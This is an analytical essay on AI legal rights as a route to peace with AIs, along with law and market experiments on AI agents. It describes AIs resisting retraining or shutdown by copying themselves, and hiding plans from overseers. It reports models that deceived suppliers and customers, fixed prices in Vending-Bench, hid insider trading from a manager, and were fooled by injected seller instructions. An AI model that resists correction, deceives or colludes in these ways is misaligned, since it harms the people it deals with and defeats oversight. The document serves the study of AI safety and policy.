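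An AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less to the owner than one whose goals overlap by 80%. The owner will therefore want to retrain or replace the first AI. Either would stop the AI from getting what it wants, so it has a reason to resist, perhaps by copying itself to other computers. The police and the government would side with the owner, which gives the AI a reason to see people in general as a threat.

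Salib and Goldstein model relations between people and AIs as a game in which each side either attacks the other or ignores it. To attack is to try to disable the other side permanently. People could attack by, for example, shutting the AIs down or retraining them.

| | People attack | People ignore the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | AIs 1,000, people 1,000 | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| **AIs ignore people** | AIs 0, people 5,000 | AIs 3,000, people 3,000 |

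If people attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people ignore them, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better in both cases, and the same is true for people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AIs with punishment would not help, because they already expect people to shut them down.

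Salib and Goldstein chose the numbers for illustration, and only their order matters. They assume that a successful attacker gains resources, that fighting destroys some of them, and that attacking is better than having to defend. They accept that another game might describe the situation better, but chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

### Why a right not to be harmed is not enough

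The law could forbid companies to delete an AI or change its goals without its consent, but still let them direct all of its work. In Salib and Goldstein's model, people then get a payoff of 3,500 by exploiting an AI that obeys, and the AI gets 1,500. The AI would get only 1,000 by fighting back, and people would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone. The two sides therefore stay at peace, though people still exploit the AI.

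This peace depends on the exact numbers. Suppose attacking a side that doesn't fight back is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. People would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AI, which would leave them with less than 2,999. They would do better to leave the AI alone, but then it could attack them and get 3,999, so no version of the right works with these numbers. Even with the original numbers, people who grew kinder and stopped exploiting AIs would put themselves in danger.

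The promise is also hard for the AI to believe. People lose whatever the AI gains from such a right, so the AI will expect them to take the right back once doing so benefits them.

### How small trades change the payoffs

People and AIs could not solve the problem by signing a contract not to attack each other. If one side broke the contract and won, no court would be left to enforce it. But a court can enforce an ordinary trade, such as computing time for a new vaccine.

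Such a sale is itself a small prisoner's dilemma. If both sides deliver, each gets 3. Without a court, a side that takes the goods and gives nothing back gets 5, so neither will risk going first. If the cheated side can sue, the cheat gets only 2, so both do best by delivering.

Each trade gains each side 3, while a successful attack gains the attacker 5,000. But an attack ends all further trade. If neither side attacks, they can trade again the next day, and after 1,667 trades each has gained 5,001. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both would rather keep trading than attack.

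Contracts need other rights to support them. If an AI had no property rights, its owner could take whatever it earned, and if it could not sue for harm, anyone could threaten to wreck its servers unless it accepted a bad deal. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs the rights people have to improve themselves, reproduce and keep their affairs private, because AIs could use these to become much more powerful, quickly or in secret. They take no firm position on whether AIs should vote, and note that American courts enforce the contracts of foreign companies that have no political rights.

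They also cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less violence between the two groups. In a randomised trial, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The trial is good evidence that a financial stake can change how people vote, but weaker evidence about an agent that could seize the companies instead of buying their shares.

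### How long does trade have to last?

Trade does not remove the danger completely. Each side prefers trading only if it expects the other to trade too, so both could still attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak. People would then be giving up the profits of full ownership voluntarily, which would show AIs that they intended to honor the rights.

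The total of 5,001 also counts a gain in the distant future as fully as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later gains would in general just mean that more trades were needed. But with their numbers, discounting could make attacking the better choice however many trades are planned. Suppose each trade carries a small chance, q, of being the last. The expected total is then 3/q, which exceeds 5,000 only if q is below 0.0006. If q is 0.001, the total can't exceed 3,000. With one trade a day, trading beats attacking only if the chance that trade ends within a year is below about 20%.

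A known end date would be worse, because if both sides knew that trade would stop being worthwhile in 2050, each would want to attack shortly before the other did, and by the same reasoning would want to attack now. In the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, the host, Filan, asked how worried people should be about this, and Salib answered "medium worried". He thought the argument for giving AIs these rights held as long as neither side could foresee the end of profitable trade.

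The model also fixes the payoff from a successful attack at 5,000, no matter how rich the two sides become through trade. If people's wealth grew faster than the AIs' gains from trading with them, an attack would become more tempting each year.

An attack must also remain risky or expensive for an AI. War would carry little risk or expense only if the AI had cheap weapons that killed people without damaging anything it wanted, and that worked before anyone could retaliate. Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could deter an attack with an off switch that worked only some of the time, or with a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips after an attack. People can live without such chips more easily than AIs can.

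### If people have nothing left to sell

One objection is that AIs might soon gain very little from human work. Salib and Goldstein reply that comparative advantage could still make trade with humans worthwhile, depending on which resource the AIs are short of. They imagine an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. If it is short of chips, it may hire people to maintain its servers so that it can use every chip to search for primes. If it is short of electricity, it would rather let those people starve than use electricity to keep them fed and warm.

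Filan also raised the concerns that wages could fall below what people need to live on and that explaining a job to a person could cost an AI more than doing it. Salib agreed that both could happen.

People without work could still sell or rent things to AIs, but this protects them less than working would. An AI that killed a mechanic would have to find somebody else to do the repairs, but if it killed its landlord it would still have the land and no longer pay rent. Salib and Goldstein's argument therefore applies to people mainly as workers, while Hanson expected them to live on what they owned.

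### A stake in the same rules

Assadi makes a separate case for AI property rights that doesn't depend on people having anything to sell. An AI with property has something to lose if property stops being safe. His example is a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants only to have as many paperclips as possible. It might like to turn the whole world into paperclips, but it could also work, invest and buy them. If it can't take over alone, a revolt puts its savings at risk.

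Hanson's argument assumes that AIs rely on secure property themselves. An AI that cannot legally own anything has much less reason to care whether property is secure, so it might join in seizing property for a very small gain. Letting AIs own property gives them a reason to care, although it does not ensure that they will see an attack on human owners as a threat to themselves.

Assadi also thinks that denying AIs rights would give them a common cause. He points to slave revolts in which the rebels killed free people indiscriminately, as in the 1804 massacre of the French in Haiti.

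Assadi's proposal follows Hanson's advice to put people and AIs under the same institutions. Salib and Goldstein's fits it less well, because their AIs could own property and trade but would lack some rights that people have and owe duties that people do not. To apply those rules, courts would have to decide who counts as an AI, and AIs that later wanted to exclude people could use the same legal boundary. Lawmakers could partly avoid this by attaching the duties to dangerous abilities. For example, they could require any person, company or AI that controls a very large amount of computing power to report how they use it.

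Assadi also expects rights to improve AIs' goals, which Salib and Goldstein take as given. If AIs could demand wages, a company could recover its training costs only by building AIs that wanted to repay it, so it would have a stronger commercial reason to solve alignment. But an AI could want to repay a company without caring about people in general. An AI that handed over everything it earned would also have no savings to protect, so the two parts of Assadi's argument are compatible only if the AI repays a limited amount and keeps the rest.

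His case depends on AIs joining the economy gradually. He estimated a 5–10% chance that software improvements alone would cause a sudden explosion in AI ability, and called the data behind such estimates extremely noisy.

### Would rights make AIs more dangerous?

An AI that can own property can also save up for weapons, political influence or research into making itself more capable. Rights could therefore eliminate any chance people had of defeating it.

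Salib and Goldstein reply that a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway, so at worst the rights delay the war. This reply relies heavily on the assumption that the starting game is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose war is certain without rights, and people have a 50% chance of surviving it. Granting rights then improves their odds if the chance of a later, unwinnable war is below 50%. If war without rights is only 40% likely, people already have an 80% chance of surviving, and rights help only if the chance of the later war is below 20%. Salib and Goldstein say that the starting game might not be a prisoner's dilemma, so the benefit is less certain than their conclusion suggests.

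They also want AIs to have duties. The law could ban AIs from improving themselves without human oversight and from buying weapons, and could make them report how they use their computing power. Fines would depend on how much a violation helped an AI escape control, because it might not have caused visible harm yet. Rights make such rules easier to enforce. A court can fine an AI that has money, and can fine it more for a worse offence, but an AI that already expects to be deleted has little to fear from a court.

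Salib and Goldstein are not very worried about granting rights too early. They think that after a failed AI takeover, people would unite against sharing the world with AIs, and the rights would not stop them. That may reassure people, but it also gives AIs a reason to doubt the rights, because an AI that had never harmed anyone might fear losing everything over what another AI did. A rule that punished only the offenders would make the rights easier to trust, if people could tell the offenders from the rest.

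### Why bargains fail

War destroys things both sides could have shared, so there should usually be a deal both prefer to fighting. In the 2011 spoken debate, Yudkowsky objected that by this logic wars would never happen.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses a standard model of war in which two sides divide a pot of resources. If each has a 50% chance of winning and war destroys 20% of the pot, each can expect 40% of the original pot from fighting, so both would accept an even split. Goldstein identifies three problems that could prevent people and AIs from making or keeping such a deal.

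One is hidden information. Suppose each side believes it has a 70% chance of winning. Each then expects 56% of the pot from war, and no division can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between people and AIs, because AI abilities are hard to measure, there has been no such war to learn from, and either side may bluff. Salib told Filan that uncertainty alone need not cause a war, because two sides that are equally unsure can still agree on the odds. Good tests of AI abilities would help, which is also a reason to deny AIs full privacy.

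A shift in power can cause a war even when both sides know the odds exactly. Suppose people have a 70% chance of winning a war against AIs this year but only a 20% chance from next year on, and that war permanently destroys a fifth of the world's income and leaves the rest to the winner. If people fight now, they can expect 56% of the original income each year, or about 6.2 years' worth over eleven years. If they wait, they can get at most all of the income this year and 36% in each of the next ten, because the AIs could then expect 64% from war and would accept no less. That adds up to 4.6 years' worth, so people do better by attacking now.

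The AIs could offer people 60% of the income every year, which both sides would prefer to war. But nobody could enforce the offer once the AIs were stronger.

Goldstein's remedy is to limit how fast AIs become more capable. He warns that some bargains themselves shift power. An AI that agrees to an off switch becomes weaker, and people who let an AI improve itself become relatively weaker. Trade can have the same effect. Filan imagined paying an AI in chips to treat a mole on his back, only for the AI to use the chips to get better at war before it did the work. Salib and Goldstein say that trade avoids this problem because both sides gain from it, but one side can grow richer and still become weaker relative to the other.

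The third problem is a lack of shared focal points. People limit their wars by sparing cities and civilians or by stopping at a border, partly because each side fears retaliation in kind. AIs may have no cities or civilians, and their data centres may stand in the middle of human cities. Goldstein suggests giving AIs a territory, such as Antarctica, or publishing a list that matches each human city to a group of the AIs' computers. A separate territory would create a clear border, but it would also divide the world into an AI side and a human side, which Hanson and Assadi hoped to avoid. Shared property law might serve some of the same purpose without a border, since an AI that owned a data centre and a person who owned a house would each understand what it meant to leave the other's property alone.

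Goldstein also recommends property and contract rights, because trade gives both sides more to lose from war. In his account, however, these rights do not help either side judge the other's strength or stop the balance of power from changing.

### Which AI is the owner?

Suppose a model runs as a thousand copies, and one copy earns $1 million by designing a drug. If the money belongs to that copy, it may have no owner once the copy finishes the job and shuts down. The law could instead treat the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how every copy behaves, as the owner. Then any copy could spend what another had earned, and a fine for one copy's fraud would fall on all of them.

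If copies of an AI all want to find prime numbers, it may make little difference to them which one has the money. Salib and Goldstein suggest treating identical copies that can coordinate as one decision-maker. That makes ownership simpler but safety harder, because a single agent could control a million accounts. This is one reason they would not let AIs copy themselves freely.

If a company changes an AI's goals by retraining it, the new version might inherit the old one's savings and debts, or it might count as a different owner. If debts ended with retraining, an AI could escape a fine by having its weights slightly altered. If savings passed to the new version, the old one would have less reason to protect them, because the new one might spend them on things the old one didn't care about.

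The special corporations proposed in *How to Count AIs* could give an AI's money a stable legal owner. A creditor could sue the corporation no matter which model was running it. But fining the corporation deters the AI running it only if that AI cares what happens to the corporation. An AI that expects to be replaced next month might empty the corporation's account before then.

The same problem arises when companies train AIs. Training improves a model through many small changes, and at some point the model might become capable enough to qualify for rights. Filan asked whether the company would then have to stop training it. He suggested that the company could release that version and continue training a copy, but each later version might refuse to take part. Salib said he had not thought about this much, but he would generally grant rights when it is unclear whether an AI qualifies.

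Safety tests would have to change too. An AI that expects to be deleted for failing a test has the same reason to cheat or resist as an AI without rights. Salib thought a bad result could instead lead to stricter duties, such as closer reporting. He still would not want people to release an AI that valued human suffering above everything else.

### Who would build an AI that it could not own?

Training an advanced AI is expensive, and a company recovers the cost by selling the AI's work. If the AI could leave and work for itself, the company might never recover that money. Filan suggested that the proposal could amount to a pause in AI development. Salib agreed that a law granting full rights at once might lead companies to stop building such AIs or to move to another country. AIs built in a country that gave them no rights would still face the original game, and they could threaten people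 everywhere.

Salib also described a version in which the AI owes its maker perhaps 15% or 20% of its revenue up to a fixed limit. An AI might accept this, since otherwise nobody would have built it. If training cost $1 billion and the AI paid 15%, the company would recover its costs once the AI had earned about $6.7 billion. He gave the example of OpenAI, whose early investors accepted a limit on their returns of 100 times their investment. At that limit, the AI would have to earn about $670 billion before it was free of the debt. OpenAI has since dropped the limit in a restructuring it completed in October 2025, which makes the example less encouraging.

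The payments act as a tax on trade between people and AIs, so they slightly reduce the AIs' reasons to keep the peace. Filan pointed out that a limit at least means the tax ends.

Companies would also face different incentives to make AIs safe. Salib thinks the AI itself should pay for most of the harm it causes, because its maker no longer controls it. He would still hold companies liable for careless training, which is when they can do the most to prevent later harm.

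### Rights and growth

Salib and Goldstein have since argued that the same rights would raise economic growth, and that this benefit would not depend on AIs being dangerous. Salib told Filan that the rights would help people even if AIs wanted exactly what people want, partly because of prices. If a hospital, a weather service and a drug company all want the same hour of an AI's time, even an AI that wants only to help has to find out where that hour would do the most good. It can learn something from what each is willing to pay that it could not easily work out alone.

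AI companies already sell their models' time, so this argument does not by itself require AIs to have rights. Rights would, however, give an AI a reason to look for better uses of its time. An AI that keeps none of its earnings may have no reason to mention that it could be doing something more valuable. Salib and Goldstein note in their first article that people might get more out of even a weak AI by bargaining with it than by commanding it.

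People gain from the extra growth only if enough of it reaches them. Suppose giving AIs property and contract rights makes the economy 50% larger. People would have 20% more than before if AIs kept 20% of all income for their own purposes, but 10% less than before if AIs kept 40%.

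## How do law and markets handle AI agents today?

AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) already buy, sell and negotiate. In December 2026, however, none could own property or sue in the United States. Hanson expected AIs to respect the law because they would rely on it to protect what they owned. But today everything an AI earns belongs to a person or company, and a person or company is liable for its mistakes.

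### Who owns what an AI earns

Only a legal person, such as a human or a corporation, can own property, make a contract in its own name or sue. American courts have refused to give AI even narrow forms of legal recognition. A federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that an AI could not be the inventor on a patent, and another ruled in 2025 that an AI could not be the author of a copyrighted work.

AIs can still make deals for people. Nearly every U.S. state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which two computer programs can form a contract that no human has read. If a bakery's agent orders flour from a mill's agent, the bakery owes the money and can sue if the flour never comes.

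Air Canada's website chatbot gave a grieving passenger wrong information about discounted fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument in 2024 and made the airline pay.

Several states have banned AI personhood. *Can AI Be Conscious in Ohio* counts twelve states where legislators have introduced bills since 2022 to deny AI personhood, declare that AI is not conscious, or do something related. Four of the bills have become law, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee.

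The first of these laws, Idaho's, had little to do with AI. Its supporters were mainly reacting to campaigns to give rivers and other natural features legal rights. The law, reprinted in *Idaho Legislation*, denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects". A similar bill in Washington State covers atmospheric gases and the weather, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

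Newer bills deal with AI directly. Those in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would stop an AI from owning property, holding corporate office or bearing responsibility for harm, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*. Oklahoma's House passed its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. The bill's sponsor told a reporter that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood*.

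The bills do not always pass. *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) reported in November that Ohio's legislature would probably miss its December deadline to pass any AI rules. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) describes a Democratic legislator's proposal under which AI could not be considered a person or used as a shield from criminal liability.

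Many sponsors of bills on AI personhood want to stop companies from blaming their software for accidents. Others cite the belief that only humans bear God's image, or say that the bills will protect children from unhealthy attachments to chatbots. *Can AI Be Conscious in Ohio* says it is unclear whether personhood would make AI safer or more dangerous, and suggests that legislators leave the question open.

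Legislatures can repeal these laws, so The Regulatory Review overstates its case when it argues that they close the question permanently because none has an expiry date. But the laws do create a formal distinction between people and AIs, and Hanson wanted as few of those as possible. They also deny AIs the stake in secure property that Assadi wants them to have.

### Companies with software in charge

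Idaho's law does not change the legal status of existing corporations, and corporations may offer a way around the bans. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in the 2010s that a person could set up a limited liability company, write an operating agreement that binds it to follow a program's decisions, and then resign as its only member. The company could still own a bank account and sign leases, with no human owning or running it. Many states dissolve a company that has had no members for ninety days, so Bayern suggested using two companies that own each other.

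Other lawyers doubt that courts would tolerate such a company for long. Since 2021, Wyoming has allowed a less extreme kind of company, which members own but software may manage. *How to Count AIs* proposed a special type of corporation for AIs, but no state has created one.

Software can also control money without owning it. Whoever has the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend its contents, and an AI can store a key. But if a thief copies the key and empties the wallet, the AI has no standing to sue. It would have to rely on its own security or on a human owner's lawyer, so it would have little use for the courts that Hanson expected AIs to value.

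### Who pays when an AI causes harm?

In 2008 Hanson compared AI developers to pit bull owners and wanted the developers to show that they could pay for any harm. No American state requires this of the companies that build the most capable AIs. Such a requirement matters because an ordinary lawsuit stops working as a deterrent once the damages exceed what the company is worth.

A company worth $5 billion might have a 1% chance each year of an accident that would do $100 billion of damage. For $50 million a year, it could install a safeguard that limited the damage to $10 billion. The safeguard would save society an average of $900 million a year but save the company nothing, because an accident of either size would bankrupt it. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes the same point with an AI that kills a million people, since a firm that is already bankrupt has no financial reason to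 avoid killing more.

A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI proposes charging companies for near misses instead. When an AI does modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that did not happen. If the company above has a 20% chance of a near miss each year, and the catastrophe has an expected cost of $1 billion a year, the court should charge $5 billion per near miss. With the safeguard, the right charge falls to $500 million. Spending $50 million on the safeguard now saves the company an average of $900 million a year, so the company installs it.

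The example works only because $5 billion is exactly what the company can pay. If near misses were four times rarer, the charge would have to be $20 billion, and the company would need insurance.

Hanson worked out a version of this for a local takeover in Overcoming Bias' *Foom Liability*. He reasoned that foom requires so many things to happen together that for every AI that took over, there should be many that came close and failed. He would make owners strictly liable, meaning that they would pay even if they had been careful, as people who use dynamite or keep tigers already do. The damages would be

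D = (M + H) × F^N

H is the harm to the victims. M and F are numbers that legislators would choose, with M above 0 and F above 1. N is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm:

- the AI was improving itself;
- it acted as an agent;
- it could do a wide range of tasks;
- it deceived people intentionally;
- its owners monitored it negligently;
- its values changed greatly;
- it fought its owners for control of itself;
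- it stole property from someone other than its owners.

Suppose M is $1 million and F is 2. An agent that lied to a bank and stole $2 million would show three of the signs, and its owner would owe $3 million × 2³ = $24 million. If the agent had also been improving itself and resisting its owner, the owner would owe $96 million. Owners who might owe such sums would have to carry insurance.

Hanson offered the rule as a compromise that would do little harm if the danger of foom was low and help a lot if it was high. He quoted Yudkowsky as saying that if governments enforced it worldwide, "I could see it actually helping." A reply on LessWrong, also called *Foom Liability*, described an initial impression that the rule was a near-total ban on advanced AI, but ended up favoring it over a ban or a pause. It suggested that the most ambitious developers carry insurance for $10 billion to $100 billion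 of damage.

Hanson's formula works only if people can see near misses. An AI that hid its plans well would produce no visible near misses until it was too strong for any court to restrain, and Yudkowsky expects a very capable AI to do this. The formula is better suited to gradual progress, in which clumsy AIs fail at deceit before skilful ones succeed.

Insurers cover far smaller sums. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new kinds of AI risk. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced clauses that let them exclude harm caused by generative AI. A few new insurers sell cover for AI agents and test the agents first, much as Hanson hoped. They mostly cover business losses, such as a refund that a chatbot wrongly promised.

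Legislators have concentrated on disclosure and particular harms. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It defines damage above $1 billion as catastrophic but caps fines at $1 million per violation. Another California law, in force since January 2026, bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. From 9 December 2026, the European Union's revised product liability rules will treat software, including AI, as a product, so its makers can owe compensation for a defect even if nobody was careless.

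Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reported that eight states had also sued OpenAI in October for allegedly hurting children and deceiving adults. Under the New York law, which takes effect in January, the attorney general can sue a developer whose companion chatbot behaves in banned ways with a child, and a court could order the developer to shut the chatbot down. These cases support Hanson's view that ordinary law can deal with many AI harms as they appear, but they all rely on a solvent company with human managers.

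### AI agents as shopkeepers

In the 2011 spoken debate, Hanson said that most software is socially compliant. That fairly described a payroll program, which deducts the right tax because a programmer wrote the rule into it. But an AI agent works out for itself how to reach a goal, and its makers cannot list in advance everything it might try.

In spring 2025 the AI developer Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic ran the trial, called Project Vend, with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to manage. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message, while people filled the fridge.

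It ran the shop badly. It ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and gave Anthropic's employees a discount even though they were nearly all of its customers. It also told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. The shop started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800.

A second phase, published that December, used newer models and better tools, and the shop mostly made money. Breaking the law was now a bigger problem than losing money. An employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The agent and the second AI that acted as its chief executive both favored the deal until someone pointed out that Congress had banned onion futures in 1958. The agent also offered a person work as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum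 wage of $16.50. It had apparently not checked either rule, and in both cases a human was there to object.

Andon Labs also runs a simulation called Vending-Bench, in which an agent starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2 to operate a vending machine. In the first version, in February 2025, the best model finished with about $2,200 on average, while a human on the same task finished with $844. The model was far less consistent than that average suggests. In one run it treated the business as closed and, when the daily fee was still charged, tried to report it to the FBI as a cybercrime.

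A harder version simulates a full year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished it with about $8,000, the highest score at the time. Andon Labs had told it to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. The model promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send the money. To get lower prices, it also falsely told suppliers that it bought only from them.

In a competitive version, where several AIs run machines at the same location and can email one another, Opus 4.6 persuaded its rivals to fix prices, which would be a crime for human shopkeepers in the United States. The cartel resembles, on a small scale, what Yudkowsky feared, because the AIs quickly agreed on a plan that benefited them all at the expense of outsiders. But Opus 4.6 also cheated the other members by sending those who asked for help to expensive suppliers and keeping the cheap ones to itself. AIs that easily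 agree to exploit outsiders may still be unable to trust one another, which is the part of Hanson's argument that Yudkowsky dismissed most quickly.

These results are weak evidence about ordinary use, where the model may behave honestly. The instruction practically invited ruthlessness, and in some runs the model showed signs of detecting that it was in a simulation.

AIs may be able to collude without communicating. The economists Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms in a simulated market. The two agents could see each other's past prices but could not communicate. They settled on prices well above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. American law on price-fixing generally requires an agreement, so it might not apply to two programs that each separately avoided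 a price war because it would be unprofitable.

### Markets where AIs deal with AIs

Microsoft tested a larger market in November 2025 with Magentic Marketplace, a simulation in which 100 AI customers dealt with 300 AI businesses, such as restaurants and builders. The customers tended to accept the first reasonable offer, so replying quickly gave a business ten to thirty times as much advantage as making a better offer. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted attempts at manipulation, but some other models were fooled by fake credentials or by instructions hidden in a seller's message, and sent all their payments to the dishonest seller.

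A market like this does not yet have the institutions that Hanson's argument depends on. In human markets, bad sellers lose customers as their reputation suffers, but only if buyers compare offers. Microsoft could fix many of the faults by redesigning the market or using better models. Until then, a business could do very well by answering a second sooner than its competitors.

In Project Deal, a trial market that Anthropic described in April 2026, Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees, each with a budget of $100. The agents completed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. In some rounds, Anthropic gave part of the group a stronger model than the rest. Those employees got better prices, and the others did not notice that they had done worse.

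That result is relevant to the hope that people could protect themselves by hiring loyal AIs. Every agent in Project Deal was working for its human, yet the people who got worse deals could not tell. The sums were small and all the participants worked for the same company. But a pensioner whose AI adviser was slightly worse than the bank's might lose a little on every transaction for years.

### Agents that refuse illegal orders

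AI agents don't face the risk of prison that can deter people from crimes such as price fixing. In a 2025 law review article on "law-following AI", Cullen O'Keefe and three colleagues proposed building respect for the law into the agents themselves. They worry about what they call AI henchmen, agents that are loyal to their users and will break any law to serve them. Such an agent would shred evidence if told to, whereas a human employee might refuse out of conscience or fear of prosecution.

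Under one proposal, developers would train agents to refuse to violate at least the most important laws, such as criminal prohibitions and constitutional rights, no matter who gives the order. The law would give AIs duties without giving them rights or making them legal persons. It would be especially strict about agents that do government work, because they could help an official seize power.

The proposal for law-following AI reverses the approach of Salib and Goldstein, who would give AIs property so that they had something to lose by breaking the law. A law-following AI would obey even if it owned nothing, so its good behaviour depends entirely on training and would fail if training gave it a goal its makers didn't intend. The proposal is also in tension with bills that declare AI unable to bear responsibility, though a legislature could impose duties on an AI and still make its owner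 pay.

Telling an agent what the law is may not be enough to make it comply. In 2023 Apollo Research, which tests AIs for deception, had GPT-4 trade shares for a simulated company that was under pressure to make money. The model received a tip about a secret merger and a warning that its manager did not approve of insider trading. It traded on the tip in about three-quarters of the runs, and when it did, it usually hid the reason from its manager. Later models may do better on this test, but they may also be better at recognising that it is a test.

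Some laws are also too vague for an agent to follow by applying a simple rule. An agent that drafts advertisements has to judge what counts as misleading, and lawyers often disagree about that. An agent that refused every doubtful request would be much less useful, so customers might prefer a less scrupulous competitor. This is a reason to legally require agents to follow the law, as O'Keefe and his colleagues want for the agents with the most power to do harm.

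Hanson's 2011 remark holds up reasonably well for AIs that people supervise and can correct. The shop in Project Vend improved, and no illegal onion purchase took place. However, the agents in these trials were weaker than the people around them, could gain only a few thousand dollars by cheating, and had no chance to take over the courts that might have punished them.

### Is one developer pulling ahead?

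Hanson's picture also depends on no AI project getting far ahead of the others. The leading projects' public models have been close in performance. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index compared models using scores from a website where users choose between two anonymous answers. In early 2025 the best model scored about 0.7% higher than the second best, which means users would prefer its answer about 51% of the time. It scored 5.4% higher than the tenth best, which means users would prefer its answer about 60% of the time. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each had the strongest public model at some point since 2024.

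Spending is more concentrated than these scores suggest. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, which owns part of Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received almost 90% of what businesses spent on language models in 2025. An economy with millions of AI agents may therefore contain only a few kinds of AI, which creates a risk that many agents share the same flaws.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how much the leading developers can keep to themselves. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall. It also estimated that Chinese models, which include many of the strongest open ones, had lagged by an average of seven months since 2023. These gaps are short compared with the lead of up to a year that Hanson expected in 2008 for the leading em project. But the estimates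 cover only released models, and the most advanced models may not have been released.

In 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff had unusual access, including interviews with about fifteen employees and internal data on released and unreleased models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

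Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic's scores on an index of many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR thought that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that rivals might tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

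Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI's help would now be about 1.2.

In 2008 Yudkowsky suggested testing whether a technology was speeding up its own development by taking the newest version away from the engineers and seeing how much they slowed down. He guessed that Intel's chip designers would barely notice if they had to use ten-year-old computers. On METR's estimate, Anthropic's researchers would notice a great deal. This is the feedback loop Yudkowsky described, though it runs at a modest speed and still involves people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts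 of training on its own, though researchers saw early signs that it might soon. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would keep the pace from rising further over the next year.

Whether this helps one company pull ahead depends on whether its rivals speed up too. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and moves at 1.9 times the old pace. If its rival stays at the old pace, the lead grows within a year to almost fourteen months of progress at that pace. If the rival also reaches 1.9, the lead stays at three months of old-pace progress, which the rival can now cover in about seven weeks. The race would stay close, as Hanson expected, if every developer could buy the AI tools, but not if one developer kept its tools and methods secret.

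Anthropic evidently thinks some of its methods are worth keeping secret. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The company in Hanson's UberTool example similarly sells minor products and keeps its main advances private. Anthropic, by contrast, sells access to very capable models, and its rivals can buy similar ones elsewhere. Still, the redactions are hard to reconcile with the idea that developers freely share what they learn.

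They also leave outsiders dependent on METR's judgement. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check before METR had reached any conclusion. The check concerned how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. A court can demand documents, which makes it a stronger institution than an auditor that needs a company's permission to look.

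The checks are also slow compared with the technology. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, sixteen weeks after that date. At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic would have made about seven months' worth of progress in that time. Such a delay is tolerable while the AIs still need human researchers, but would not be if AIs improved as fast as Yudkowsky feared.
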